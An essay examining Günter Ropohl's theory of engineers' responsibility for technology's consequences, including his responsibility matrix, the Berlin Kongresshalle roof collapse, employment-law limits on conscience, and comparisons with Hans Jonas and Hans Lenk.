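# Günter Ropohl on who is responsible for the consequences of technology

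## Ropohl and his concept of responsibility

Günter Ropohl (1939–2017) was a German engineer and philosopher of technology who worked for decades on the question of who is responsible for technology's consequences. He studied mechanical engineering and philosophy in Stuttgart and took an engineering doctorate in 1970. In 1978 he completed his habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor, in Karlsruhe under the philosopher Hans Lenk. Grunwald's *On the death of Hans Lenk* counts Lenk among the pioneers of technology ethics in Germany. Ropohl held a chair in Frankfurt from 1981 until he retired in 2004. *Ehrungen und Jubiläen* (2004), in the university newspaper, describes his field as the study of work with a focus on "general technology". He was active for many years in the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), the German engineers' association,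 and contributed to its 1991 guideline on technology assessment, the organised study and evaluation of a technology's consequences against social values.

German engineers heard a lot about their responsibility in those years, much of it in speeches. Ropohl replied that a single engineer can be responsible for only a small part of a technology's consequences, and that firms, professional associations and the state must take responsibility for the rest.

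The word *Verantwortung* (responsibility) was itself part of the difficulty. *Technik, Techniker und Verantwortung im 20. Jahrhundert in Deutschland* (Heine 2016) describes how, from the 1970s on, it became the general German term for framing moral problems. It took on the meanings of two older terms, guilt for what has happened and duty towards what is still to come. Someone who demands "more responsibility" from engineers may therefore want them to answer for past harm, think harder about future harm, or simply do their jobs well. Ropohl wanted to distinguish these meanings before blaming or exhorting anybody. He did so most compactly in "Verantwortung in der Ingenieurarbeit" (Responsibility in Engineering Work), his chapter in Maring's *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie* (2009), a volume of lectures from Karlsruhe. Some of the chapter's passages come from his 1996 book *Ethik und Technikbewertung*,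 whose conclusions he still stood by.

### Sociotechnical systems

Ropohl's ethics rests on a theory of what technology is. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London introduced the term "sociotechnical system" around the end of the 1950s, in studies of industrial work. They objected to treating machinery as given and expecting workers to adapt to it, and they wanted to design both together. Ropohl extended the idea to technology in general.

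In *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems* (1999), Ropohl starts from the "action system", which is anything that turns a starting situation into a final situation according to goals set in advance. Every such system has to do physical work, handle the information that coordinates this work, and set goals. Machines can take over many of these functions, but not goal-setting, which Ropohl considers so obviously human that he gives no argument for this. When people and machines share the functions of one action system, they form a sociotechnical system.

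When a crane moves a load, the motor lifts it, a sensor may monitor it, and the driver decides where it should go. A site manager may already have made that decision, following a schedule that the building firm drew up. Left alone, the crane does nothing for which anybody could be held responsible; its effects come about through the people who build it and use it. Since several people can shape the outcome, it may be wrong to look for "the person who did it".

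Ropohl holds that nobody can describe a system completely on just one level of its hierarchy, and he distinguishes three levels for human action: the individual, the organisation and society. All three are action systems in his sense. An organisation has goals, processes information and produces results, so on this view it acts itself and is more than a name for people acting side by side.

This set him against the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, the best-known systems theorist in Germany. For Ropohl, an action system is an empirical subject that acts, not a theoretical web of actions with no one behind them. The distinction matters for responsibility because an organisation can be held responsible only if it acts. Ropohl's main book appeared in 1979 as *Eine Systemtheorie der Technik* (A Systems Theory of Technology). He swapped its title and subtitle for the second edition because, as he explained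 in the preface (reprinted in the third edition, *Allgemeine Technologie*, 2009), he did not want readers to connect him with "Luhmannism".

A firm that pursues goals and produces results meets Ropohl's definition of an actor, but many philosophers would hold it morally responsible only if it could also understand reasons and change its actions because of them. The theory of action systems could accommodate a response to this requirement but does not provide one.

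### Weber's definition

Ropohl takes his concept of responsibility from the sociologist Max Weber. In *Politik als Beruf* (1926), a lecture on politics as a vocation first published in 1919, Weber contrasted two ways of acting morally. People who follow an ethic of conviction do what they believe is right and leave the results to God, while those who follow an ethic of responsibility accept, in the words Ropohl quotes, that one has to answer for the (foreseeable) consequences of one's action. The German verb, *aufkommen für*, can also mean paying someone's costs or making good a loss, and the usual English translation, "give an account of", loses some of that force.

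The definition is usefully narrow. Good intentions do not remove responsibility, but people are responsible only for consequences that follow from their own actions and are of a kind they could have foreseen. Both conditions will matter a great deal for engineers, who work in large teams and often cannot know what others will do with their products.

### Why role responsibility does not count

In everyday usage, people in organisations say that someone "is responsible for" purchasing, brake testing or the night shift, meaning that it is her task. Ropohl recommends that engineering ethics leave out this role responsibility. He points out that members of the Mafia also have well-defined roles and tasks, and hardly anyone would grant those a moral character. Doing what others expect of one's occupational role is therefore morally irrelevant at first glance. A closer look at the circumstances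 and consequences may show that the same dutifulness was admirable in one case and reprehensible in another.

Ropohl therefore holds that an engineer's responsibility must be measured by whether the engineer can answer to himself for the work, after thinking the task through and understanding what society expects, and not by what a superior expects.

The Mafia example proves that filling a role well does not guarantee acting well, but it does not prove that roles are morally irrelevant. If a weld fails because nobody inspected it, one first asks whose job the inspection was, and the answer bears directly on who is morally responsible. Lenk, whose chapter is next to Ropohl's in Maring's volume, keeps role responsibility on his list of types of responsibility.

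For Ropohl, diligence, punctuality and professional care get their moral quality mainly from the moral worth of the task. He therefore asks whether a task is defensible before asking whether it was done properly. Where engineers can justify the task, he in practice readmits most of what he has excluded, and they are morally responsible for carrying it out conscientiously. They have to keep up with the state of the art in their field. They also have to know the relevant regulations and see that people follow them within their own area, because state inspectors cannot be everywhere.

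Weber would not have agreed with this entirely. In the same lecture, he says that a civil servant's honour consists in carrying out an order he believes mistaken, once his objections have failed, as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. The responsibility lies with whoever gave the order. Weber called this discipline moral in the highest sense and thought the apparatus of government would fall apart without it. A political leader, by contrast, may not shift responsibility for what he does onto anyone. Ropohl applied Weber's standard for leaders to engineers, most of whom are employees and work under instruction, much as civil servants do. One can defend this step, since an engineer who builds something dangerous on orders has still built it. But it is a larger step than the quotation from Weber suggests, and it already involves the conflict between conscience and employer that limits what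 individual engineers can do.

### Seven questions, three answers each

In the sense that remains, responsibility is a relation with several parts. "She is responsible" is incomplete, rather like "she gave", because it leaves out what she is responsible for, on what ground, and before whom. Ropohl counts seven such parts and lists three possible answers for each.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
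| **A.** Who is responsible? | individual | corporation | society |
| **B.** What does the bearer answer for having done? | action | product | omission |
| **C.** For what results? | foreseeable consequences | unforeseeable consequences | remote and late consequences |
| **D.** On what ground? | moral rules | social values | state laws |
| **E.** Before whom or what? | conscience | judgement of others | court |
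| **F.** When? | beforehand (prospective) | at the moment | afterwards (retrospective) |
| **G.** How? | actively | virtually | passively |

Ropohl uses the entry "corporation" (*Korporation*) for any organisation that acts as a unit, from a small business to a large company, so it is broader than the English legal term. People are responsible "actively" when they take responsibility on themselves and "passively" when others call them to account. Ropohl does not explain "virtually", but it most likely means that someone is ready to answer if asked.

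The format comes from the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who called such a grid a "morphological matrix" and used it as a tool for invention. The user picks one entry from every row and looks at the combination. Three choices in each of seven rows give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, which is why Ropohl speaks of more than 2,000 possible types of responsibility. He adds that limiting each row to three answers is itself a simplification to keep the table readable.

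The number is less impressive than it looks because some entries overlap. Consequences are either foreseeable or not, so the first two entries in row C already cover all of them. The entry "remote and late" overlaps with both, since the late effects of a building material might be foreseeable or unforeseeable. It is also hard to say what some combinations would mean, such as a corporation answering to its conscience.

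Row C also fits poorly with Weber's definition, which the matrix is meant to spell out. Weber speaks of foreseeable consequences, but a third of all the types (3⁶ = 729) contain the entry "unforeseeable consequences" and so fall outside his definition. These types are not absurd, since courts do impose liability without fault, for example on the keeper of a car, whether or not that person could have foreseen the accident. But someone who accepts them has accepted a wider concept of responsibility than Weber's, and Ropohl does not mark the change. It is perhaps best to read the matrix as a list of everything people might mean by "responsibility", without assuming that Ropohl thinks every combination is a justified demand. Heine, who cites a 1994 article for the matrix, points to the philosopher Micha Werner's critical reading of Ropohl as a sign of how far opinions on the concept differ.

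### Two types worked through

Ropohl's first example is legal liability, described here with the codes from the table. An individual (A1) has acted (B1), with consequences he could have foreseen (C1). Someone else calls him to account (G3), and a court (E3) judges the case afterwards (F3) under state laws (D3). He may have to make good the damage.

Careful people try never to get there. They think about possible consequences in advance and drop a risky plan if in doubt. That moves the last two entries from F3 and G3 to F1 and G1, and it leads towards the second example, the responsibility that people usually have in mind when they appeal to engineers. Ropohl locates it in the first column, read from top to bottom: an individual answers for an action and its foreseeable consequences, on the ground of moral rules, before conscience, beforehand and actively. Sometimes one has to add the product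 (B2) to the action. (With that addition the type has two entries in one row, so the rule of one entry per row holds only loosely.)

Ropohl's engineer has a demanding job. He should direct his work towards the general good, consider all conceivable consequences of a project, and check whether they fit the values that prevail in society. If a consequence is generally unacceptable, he should change the design, and if no change helps, give the project up. He should also be ready at any time to defend his decisions to other people. Two of these duties belong in the second column, since checking a project against society's values falls under D2 and answering to other people falls under E2. The engineer therefore relies less on his conscience alone than the first column implies. This is probably good, because someone who consults only his own conscience can justify nearly anything.

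Ropohl thinks engineers can meet part of this demand with ordinary imagination. They can list the emissions that a technical principle unavoidably produces, from noise to electromagnetic fields, and ask openly whether people should have to put up with them. Nobody needs special training to see that a railway line does not belong outside the bedroom windows of a residential area. Radiation from electronic devices is harder to assess, because an engineer may know that it occurs but be unable to judge whether it harms the body. In that case, acting responsibly means raising the suspicion early and pressing for the right specialists to examine it.

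Ropohl's most pointed example is the mobile phone. He believes the engineers who first saw its uses could also have foreseen an epidemic of telephoning, and could have worked out that society would need rules about when and where people may use it. That may be asking a lot, since the phone's effects were easier to see in 2009 than in 1985. Even if the engineers could have foreseen them, they could only have warned that rules were needed, and somebody else would have had to make them.

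The top row of Ropohl's matrix specifies who is responsible, which can be an individual, a corporation or society. Replacing the individual with a corporation (A2) and the action with a product (B2) in the liability type gives the case of a firm that has to pay for a defective product. Combining society (A3) with an omission (B3) gives the case of a society that let a technology spread and failed to regulate it. Ropohl's scheme covers both cases with ordinary entries, but an ethics that begins with what the good engineer should do has no terms for them. His systems theory supports including organisations and societies because it treats them as able to act. This support is stronger for legal than for moral responsibility. In the neighbouring chapter, Lenk has no doubt that firms have responsibilities towards their customers, but regards it as an open problem whether these can be moral ones.

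The matrix does not show how much responsibility each party bears. Suppose a machine injures its operator, and a designer, the manufacturer and a legislature that neglected safety rules all contributed. One can write a separate line of seven entries for each of the three, and all three lines may be correct. But the matrix does not determine whether the designer bears half of the responsibility or a hundredth, whether the manufacturer's share reduces the designer's, or who has to act first when each is waiting for the other two.

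## Why the individual engineer cannot carry the responsibility

Ropohl begins his chapter with the collapse of part of the concrete roof of the Kongresshalle, a congress hall in Berlin, 23 years after its construction. Few people were using the building, so the collapse killed only one person and injured four, but it could have killed hundreds on a busier day.

According to Ropohl, one engineer had known of the danger since 1973. He had headed development of prestressed concrete, which tensioned steel holds in compression, at one of the large firms that built the hall, and had played a leading part in the project. He told the firm's board several times, in person and in writing, that the structure needed repairs. The firm did not want to act on its own initiative and told him to keep silent. Relations became so bad that he retired early under a labour court settlement. He did not alert the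 public, partly out of loyalty to the firm and partly to protect his field's reputation.

Ropohl dates the collapse of the Berlin Kongresshalle to May 1981, which is a year too late. *The Architecture*, published by Haus der Kulturen der Welt, which now occupies the hall, gives the date as 21 May 1980, as does Landesarchiv Berlin's archive photograph of the scene, *Kongresshalle, John-Foster-Dulles-Allee (Tiergarten)* (1980). The builders finished the hall in 1957, so Ropohl's own figure of 23 years also points to 1980. The engineer's first warning therefore came seven years before the collapse rather than eight.

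The story of the warning depends on Ropohl's account, which names neither the engineer nor the firm. It seems to conflict with *Partial collapse of the Berlin Congress Hall on May 21st, 1980*, in which Helmerich and Zunkel (2014) write that nobody detected early signs of failure. Both accounts can be true if the warnings never left the firm, or if the engineer worked out the danger from the design without seeing any damage. The physical causes are clearer. According to the official report, quoted by Haus der Kulturen der Welt, deficiencies in planning and construction led to corrosion and then to fractures in the steel tendons. *Teileinsturz der Kongresshalle Berlin*, a summary of the expert findings, adds that engineers in 1957 knew less about how steel under tension cracks as it corrodes. The original designers could therefore have foreseen only part of the danger. If Ropohl's story is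 right, the engineer in 1973 could foresee more of it but had no power to order the repairs.

### What engineers can still do

Ropohl starts from the Roman law principle that nobody is obliged to do more than they can (*ultra posse nemo obligatur*). Before asking engineers to be willing to take responsibility, one therefore has to ask whether they are able to.

Ropohl holds individual engineers responsible to some extent. Besides anticipating harm and changing their designs, they can discuss their concerns with colleagues and superiors and take part in professional debate, especially if they are active in an engineers' association. They can also inform the bodies that assess technology for politicians. Engineers learn about new developments before anyone else, and Ropohl thinks this puts them under an obligation. But passing information to outsiders comes close to whistleblowing, and he would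 reserve both whistleblowing and refusing to work for extreme cases. He considers the remaining room for individual moral action extremely narrow, and he gives four reasons.

### Knowledge and values

Engineers are nearly always short of time. Ropohl calls this obstacle trivial but very powerful in practice, since thinking about consequences takes longest in the areas an engineer knows least. Even with enough time, no engineer could be competent in every possible consequence of a technology and every value it affects. Engineers could, however, learn enough about neighbouring fields to talk to ecologists, psychologists or lawyers, and to know when to consult each of them. Ropohl blames the engineering faculties for not teaching this, and he believes better training would help a good deal.

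However well trained they are, engineers have no more right than other citizens to decide what is good for everyone. If they made their own values the general standard, they would be guilty of what Ropohl calls technocratic presumption. In simple cases they can follow norms that society generally accepts. Complicated cases call for a political discussion with everyone involved or affected, and Ropohl adds that nobody may impose technical risks on people against their will. Taken literally, this would give every resident along a planned railway line a veto. He does not explain how the discussion should end if one of them keeps refusing.

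Limited competence changes an engineer's duty more than it reduces it. Ropohl expects engineers who cannot judge whether a device is harmful to ask someone who can, so ignorance excuses them only where they had no reason to ask.

### Power to act

Ropohl thinks that reforms could greatly ease or even remove the other three limits in the medium term. But the limit on power comes from the division of labour, and he believes that no ethics of individuals can overcome it. He argues that responsibility depends on a causal link between an actor, an action and its consequences, so the responsibility of persons and institutions cannot extend beyond their power to act. Several features of technical work weaken the link between an engineer and the final consequences.

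The individual engineer cannot carry the responsibility partly because the people who make a product are usually not the people who use it. A product only creates possibilities for action, which users then realise. Ropohl holds the manufacturer fully responsible for the consequences of use only when the product serves one special purpose. The makers of a diesel engine cannot always know whether the buyer will put it into a bulldozer or a vehicle that launches rockets, and the makers of microprocessors and memory chips know even less. They cannot be held responsible for unplanned uses or for misuse, though they can make a product harder to misuse when they foresee the misuse. Ropohl therefore restricts his demand that engineers always examine the purposes of their work.

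These examples are better evidence that makers lack control than that they lack foresight. A chip manufacturer cannot predict which chip will end up in which missile, but it can predict that some of its chips will end up in weapons, and Weber's definition requires only that consequences be foreseeable. Ropohl also mentions in passing that sellers and buyers sometimes make their market relations anonymous on purpose, and a firm that has chosen not to know its customers can hardly use that ignorance as an excuse.

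Harm can also arise when everybody uses a product correctly. Ropohl's example is the motorway traffic jam, one of the unexpected effects of collective action that the French sociologist Raymond Boudon studied. With enough imagination, one could anticipate such jams, but a single driver cannot tell whether or when one will happen, and could not prevent it. If 4,500 cars an hour arrive at a motorway that can carry 4,000, and one driver stays at home, 4,499 remain and the jam is practically as bad as before. Ropohl concedes that one can assign partial responsibility in retrospect, but he doubts that drivers will feel responsible beforehand, because at first nobody expects so many others to do the same.

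"At first" matters because commuters who sit in the same jam every morning know what to expect but cannot change it by themselves. The same holds for more serious harms. In *Ethische Verantwortung und rechtliche Haftung*, an article on moral responsibility and legal liability, Kissling points out that road deaths, the hole in the ozone layer and global warming result from technology in normal operation. For such cases Ropohl turns to institutional responsibility, which concerns how society shapes patterns of action. A government can tackle the jam, for example, by building a railway or charging for the road.

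In a manufacturing firm, teamwork makes it hard to tell who contributed what, because dozens or even hundreds of specialists may work on one task. Ropohl imagines three of them. One asks the right question without knowing the answer. The second thinks of a solution that would never have occurred to him without the question, and the third remembers how he once made a similar solution work. Soon they can hardly say how much each contributed to the result, or whose fault it was that nobody considered an unpleasant side effect. Ropohl stresses that this happens even among colleagues of equal rank.

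Ropohl is probably right about the credit, but blame for an oversight is easier to trace. We can ask who failed to consider the side effect without working out who contributed what to the idea. Either all three failed, or the one whose task it was to check did. Blaming only that person depends on role responsibility, which Ropohl excluded from engineering ethics at the start. A firm could close much of this gap by making one person responsible for looking for side effects and by keeping a record of objections.

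Most teams have a boss, and the firm sets the goals, so an engineer's action becomes one element in the action of a corporation. Ropohl argues that the engineer in this way loses part of the autonomy that moral responsibility requires, and so cannot answer as an individual for what the corporation does. But engineers keep some autonomy even then, as the Kongresshalle story shows. The engineer there did not set his firm's goals, yet he recognised the danger and objected.

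Finally, many firms and political bodies may work on the same line of technical development, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing, so none of them can foresee the result. In Ropohl's view, technical development is then a function of complex sociotechnical systems rather than of individual people. This leaves an accountability gap, in which no person or body can be held responsible for a harm, or each bears only part of the responsibility.

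### Does the conclusion follow?

Ropohl sums up the argument by saying that no one can personally answer any longer for what happens at the level of systems. His premises support only a weaker conclusion. If responsibility extends only as far as power, and no single person has the power to bring about or prevent a joint result, then no single person is responsible for all of it, but people may still be responsible for parts of it. To rule this out, Ropohl would have to assume that only sole control over an outcome makes someone responsible. He cannot accept that assumption, because in his next sentence he writes that responsibility under these conditions shrinks to co-responsibility, the partial share of one contributor to a joint result.

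Ropohl also calls this share marginal and says its size can usually be determined only afterwards, if at all. These are separate claims, because a share may be hard to measure and still be large. If the Kongresshalle story is accurate, the board members had the engineer's warning in writing and could have had the roof inspected. Nobody can express their responsibility as a percentage, but it was plainly greater than that of a draughtsman who worked on the plans in the 1950s.

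Ropohl asks how individuals should develop a sense of responsibility in advance when they cannot see where the practice they contribute to is leading. The question is fair for someone who designs a small component for an unknown customer, but it has much less force when the engineer sees a danger, because he can report a weak tendon without knowing the size of his own share.

The strong conclusion does hold in some cases. Suppose two factories each release a substance that is harmless by itself, and the two substances combine into a poison that nobody could have predicted. On Weber's definition, neither factory is even partly responsible for the poisoning, so the individual shares of responsibility do not add up to responsibility for the harm. This gap arises because nobody could foresee the harm. Such cases are more common in large systems, where more things interact, but a harm does not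 become unattributable merely because many people contributed to it.

### Employment law

More than three quarters of engineers are employees or civil servants. Ropohl writes that they give up their moral freedom of action when they sign the contract, because they accept the employer's right to give instructions and demand confidentiality. An engineer who starts to doubt the work also doubts his superiors. If he cannot persuade them, he normally has to put up with what he thinks is indefensible. He also risks a reputation as a troublemaker, so Ropohl assumes that many engineers suppress their doubts instead of voicing them. Such conflicts usually become known only when they reach a labour court, and he suspects there are many more, especially since industry began to cut jobs.

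The remaining options are to refuse the work or alert the public. Ropohl discusses a case of refusal that reached the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court. A pharmaceutical company had asked doctors to study a drug meant to protect against radiation. They declined because armed forces might use it in a nuclear war, and the company dismissed them. According to Ropohl, the doctors finally won. The court recognised their right to a subjective decision of conscience and held that it would be unconstitutional for outsiders to review that decision. The ruling is very probably that of 24 May 1989, on which Kort (1990) wrote a legal commentary, *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*.

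The protection is seriously limited because, as Ropohl explains, employees who refuse work on grounds of conscience keep their jobs only if the employer can find them other work. It is often hard to verify whether the employer can, and after an open conflict the answer will certainly not always favour the employee. The underlying right is freedom of conscience, which the German constitution guarantees without allowing ordinary laws to restrict it. But Witschen, in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*, observes that courts seldom apply it outside cases of conscientious objection to military service. Disputes over work with a military connection still occur. Arbeitsgericht München (2026), the labour court in Munich, considered whether an employee had to drive the "Bundeswehrtram", a tram named after the German armed forces.

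Even a successful refusal may change nothing, because a less scrupulous colleague can take over and continue the project. Kissling likewise argues that others will fill the gap left by the hero of Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists*, who hides in a madhouse to keep his discoveries from the world. Ropohl notes that in the Kongresshalle case the engineer was troubled by the firm's failure to act, and so had nothing to refuse. Telling the public would have been more effective, but German courts did not excuse such a breach of confidentiality, and legislators did not take up whistleblower protection until 2008.

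Ropohl concludes that conscientious engineers must either fight, risking their careers and their families' livelihoods, or act against their conscience. He expects most people to choose the second.

As a prediction, this is hard to dispute, but it does not follow from the Roman rule. The rule releases people from what they cannot do. Under employment law an engineer may lose his job for speaking out, but he is still able to speak. Ropohl also needs the principle that morality does not demand heroism. Most people would accept that principle up to a point, depending on what is at stake. Few would expect an engineer to give up a career over a noisy ventilator, but more would expect it if a roof could fall on several hundred people.

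### The market order

Ropohl sees the market economy behind employment law. Entrepreneurs are free to decide what to produce, and engineers are free to decide for whom to work, but once engineers have signed a contract, the employer decides what they do. Competition in turn limits the employer's freedom. When Ropohl looked closely at known conflicts, he found that managers usually neglected an engineer's concern about safety, quality or health because they were worried about the firm's position in the market. On the liberal view, nobody in particular decides the direction of technology, and Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is supposed to take care of it. Ropohl compares the hope that engineers' ethics could make up for this to squaring the circle, and he even claims that the dominant social philosophy removes the basis of any engineering ethics.

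This is an exaggeration, because safety rules change how firms compete. Ropohl himself mentions that the welfare state has restricted entrepreneurs' freedom and that much technical work is subject to laws and binding standards.

Ropohl's argument from the market also creates a difficulty for his own solution. He limits the responsibility of institutions, like that of persons, to what they have the power to do. If competition prevents managers from acting, they can offer the same excuse as their engineers and say that the state is responsible. Governments can then cite international competition, which Ropohl mentions as a further complication. Unless someone in this chain has to act despite the pressure, the same gap in responsibility reappears at each higher level.

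### Does the argument excuse individuals?

Anyone who takes part in a large project could use Ropohl's reasoning as an excuse, saying that they were one of hundreds, that they followed instructions, and that the rest was due to the system. Against this, the philosopher Walther Zimmerli, whom Kissling quotes, insists that the individual remains responsible even when it is increasingly teams and collectives that act. Kissling replies that Zimmerli misses the peculiarity of large projects, which are more than a sum of small individual ones.

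Ropohl answers the charge with the idea of co-responsibility. Engineers are not responsible for the whole, but they remain responsible for their share and for the duties within their power, from checking the purpose of their work to voicing a suspicion early. The rule that nobody is obliged to do more than they can does not excuse people who could have done something and did not.

Kissling doubts that shared responsibility can work, because with enough people on a project, each one's responsibility becomes negligibly small. He prefers to make institutions responsible, and quotes an earlier essay by Ropohl in support, but he thinks that moral responsibility then disappears and only legal liability is left.

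The arithmetic works only if responsibility is a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves, and it need not be. If three people push a car over a cliff, each has destroyed a car, and a court may hold each liable for the entire damage. Ropohl could have answered Kissling this way, but by calling the engineer's share marginal and tiny, he encourages readers to divide responsibility in the same way. He also gives no rule for when a share of responsibility obliges someone to do more than raise the matter with a superior.

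The case of the Kongresshalle engineer shows why such a rule matters. Ropohl presents him as taking his responsibility seriously and having no neutral body to turn to. Both may be true, but he also believed for years that the roof was unsafe and told nobody who could have closed the hall. Confidentiality law gave him a reason not to speak out, and the directors who silenced him bear more of the blame. His other reasons, loyalty to the firm and the good name of prestressed concrete, matter little compared with the lives of the people under the roof.

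## Ropohl's differences with Hans Jonas and Hans Lenk

Ropohl has no rule for when a danger obliges someone to act. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) proposed one, but for humanity as a whole rather than for engineers. Jonas came from a German-Jewish family, studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, and later taught in New York. He became famous with *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (The Principle of Responsibility), published in 1979.

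### Jonas's imperative

Jonas had worked out the basic idea seven years earlier in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He argued that all earlier ethics dealt with people who live at the same time and have something to do with each other. Nature seemed too strong for humans to damage, so handling it took cleverness, not morality. Nobody blamed people for the late, unintended effects of a well-considered act. Modern technology changed this because its effects reach far in space and time, many are irreversible, and they add up, so later generations have to act under conditions that earlier ones never knew. Humans now have power over the whole biosphere, and in Jonas's view this makes them responsible for it.

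Jonas concludes that ethics needs a new imperative. Theis (2019) summarises it in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung* as the demand that we act so that the effects of our behaviour are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth. By "true" or "genuine" life Jonas means more than physical survival. According to a passage that Gabriel (2018) reprints for students in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 2*, the integrity of human nature is also at stake.

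To follow the imperative, people have to predict remote effects, and Jonas admits that their ability to predict lags behind their technical power. He therefore makes it a duty to seek this knowledge and to acknowledge its limits. When forecasts conflict, he gives priority to the worse one. Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, quotes the formula *in dubio pro malo* (when in doubt, for the bad) and explains that people should treat an imagined evil like a real one. If one geologist expects a waste store to stay sealed and another expects it to leak, a government would have to plan for the leak. Jonas's main reason for this rule is that people cannot reverse many technical processes. He adds in his book that nobody may stake the existence of humanity on a bet.

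Jonas's models of a responsible person are the parent and the statesman. Parents have their responsibility by nature and statesmen take it on by choice, but both must care continuously for the whole existence of those who depend on them, with a view to their future. He regards the infant as the original object of responsibility. Schmidt, in a handout on Jonas, stresses that this relation is not reciprocal, since the parent has the power and the infant can give nothing in return. The same is true of people not yet born.

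Jonas did not think that individuals could meet the new demand by behaving like good parents. He writes in the 1972 essay that doer, deed and effect in collective action are no longer what they were among neighbours. He argues that morality must enter technology as public policy because "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed" matters. It would therefore be wrong to object that Jonas simply overlooked the division of labour.

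### Where Ropohl departs from Jonas

In 1994 Ropohl published "Das Risiko im Prinzip Verantwortung" (The Risk in the Principle of Responsibility), whose title he took from Jonas's book. It appeared in *Ethik und Sozialwissenschaften*, a journal that printed its main articles together with replies and a rejoinder. The journal's contents list, *Jahrgang 5 (1994)*, includes 31 replies, and their titles indicate what was in dispute. Rainer Berger asked whether institutions can act and whether collective responsibility is possible. Weyma Lübbe wrote about the moral relevance of probabilities, and Walther Zimmerli called his reply "The latest attack on the individual".

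Ropohl does not mention Jonas in his 2009 chapter in Maring's volume. The following contrasts between the two are inferences from that chapter.

Jonas and Ropohl both tie responsibility to power. Jonas concludes that humanity's responsibility has grown because its power has grown enormously, while Ropohl concludes that an individual engineer has little responsibility because she has little power. These conclusions are compatible, and the two men differ more over what lies between the individual and humanity. Jonas moves from the individual to public policy, and his parent and statesman, unlike Ropohl's engineer, have no employer who can give them orders. Ropohl treats the firm as an actor and so includes the place where people make most technical decisions, while someone who reads only Jonas's imperative would not learn what a company's board should do differently.

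Ropohl and Jonas also treat uncertainty differently. Ropohl follows Weber in limiting responsibility to foreseeable consequences, while Jonas holds that ignorance is no longer an excuse. The difference is smaller in practice, because Ropohl's engineer must consult specialists when in doubt. But if the specialists disagree, Jonas would follow the worse forecast, while Ropohl would want a political discussion with the people concerned.

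Jonas's rule of preferring the worse forecast works well for the Kongresshalle, where an inspection would have cost little compared with a collapse, but poorly for Ropohl's diesel engine. If the manufacturer always had to assume that the engine would drive a rocket launcher, nobody could build engines. In the chapter before Ropohl's, Hans Lenk makes a related point against Albert Schweitzer's claim that nobody can answer for a technology that cannot be controlled. Lenk replies that absolute safety does not exist, and that giving up technology would itself be a catastrophe for humanity's food and energy supply. If every option could end in catastrophe, Jonas's rule does not settle which to choose.

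Jonas could reply that he meant the rule for threats to human existence or human nature, not for every risky product. The restriction is reasonable, but it means that most engineers will rarely be able to use the rule at work.

Jonas has the stronger position on future generations. Ropohl relies on consent and discussion, but people who will live near a waste storage site in 500 years cannot consent or take part. Jonas's ethics starts from someone who cannot speak for himself, so it already covers them. Ropohl's procedure could include them only if somebody represented them.

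The best defence of Jonas is that institutions need a standard as well as a division of labour. Ropohl wants to bind industry to democratically legitimate values of the good life. If a large majority prefers cheap energy now and leaves the damage to its great-grandchildren, Ropohl's criterion gives him little ground for objecting, since the decision was democratic and the values are those of society. Jonas can say that the majority is wrong, but his position requires a demanding foundation. He believes that ethics must ultimately rest on metaphysics, which many philosophers who share his concern for the future reject.

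A standard also has to reach the people who make the decisions. Jonas, whom Nielsen-Sikora quotes, had "a certain hope" that catastrophes would educate people. The collapse of the Kongresshalle offers little support for this hope, because almost three decades later Ropohl complained that engineers still had no neutral body they could warn about such dangers.

### Lenk's types of responsibility

Lenk supervised Ropohl's habilitation and edited the collection *Technik und Ethik* with him in 1987. Lenk adopts Ropohl's term "sociotechnical system", though he would prefer to add ecology to it. Ropohl cites Lenk when treating responsibility as a relation with several parts.

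Lenk's and Ropohl's lists of these parts differ slightly. For Lenk, a bearer is responsible for something, towards an addressee, before an authority that judges, according to a criterion and within some field of action. Ropohl's matrix includes the judging authority but not the addressee. For example, the designer of a lift owes safety to its passengers but may have to answer to a court. Without the addressee, it is easy to assume that a designer who has satisfied the court has also done right by the passengers.

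Lenk then sorts responsibilities by what a person has to answer for. The types overlap, and one act can fall under several of them.

| Type | What the bearer answers for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action responsibility | what someone did, failed to do or should have prevented | an inspector who has to stop a defect |
| Role and task responsibility | the duties of a position, whether written down or customary | a designer's job description |
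| Universal moral responsibility | the good or harm that one's conduct does to others | the same duty for anyone in a comparable situation |
| Legal responsibility | compliance with the law | environmental regulations |
| Liability | damage that the bearer may not have caused | parents who pay for what a child breaks |
| Care and precaution | the welfare of those who depend on the bearer | Jonas's parent |
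| Corporate responsibility | what an organisation does | a firm's duties to its customers |

Lenk treats Jonas's concept of responsibility as only one kind among several. He accepts it as an extension of the older concept and points out that he, too, wrote in 1979 that wider possibilities of action create wider responsibilities. But he does not try to derive all other duties from Jonas's concept.

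Lenk and Ropohl disagree about role responsibility, which Ropohl excludes from engineering ethics. Lenk also mentions the Mafia, but to explain why he says "universal moral" instead of "moral". The Mafia has a morality too, and he wants a term for what holds for everyone. So he can keep role responsibility on his list and rank it below universal moral responsibility. He also recognises a higher-order moral duty to fulfil one's legal, contractual and other formal duties, so a careless weld inspector does something morally wrong as well as breaking the rules.

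Ropohl reaches much the same result for justified tasks, but Lenk's version better describes people whose duties conflict. In the early 1970s, Ford sold the Pinto, a small car whose petrol tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Lenk judges that the engineers did not violate their role responsibility within the firm, but "in a certain way" failed in their moral responsibility, because they did not keep up their criticism or make the defect public. He leaves open whether one may reproach people for not being heroes.

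### Rules for conflicting duties

Lenk offers 20 priority rules for conflicts between responsibilities. The first four come from the American business ethicist Patricia Werhane and apply in order. One first weighs the moral rights of each person concerned, such as the rights to life and safety. If equally important rights conflict, one looks for a compromise that takes everyone into account equally. Then one chooses the solution that does the least harm to all parties, and only after that may one weigh benefits against harms. Under these rules, a manufacturer may not start by comparing the price of a safety part with the expected cost of compensation.

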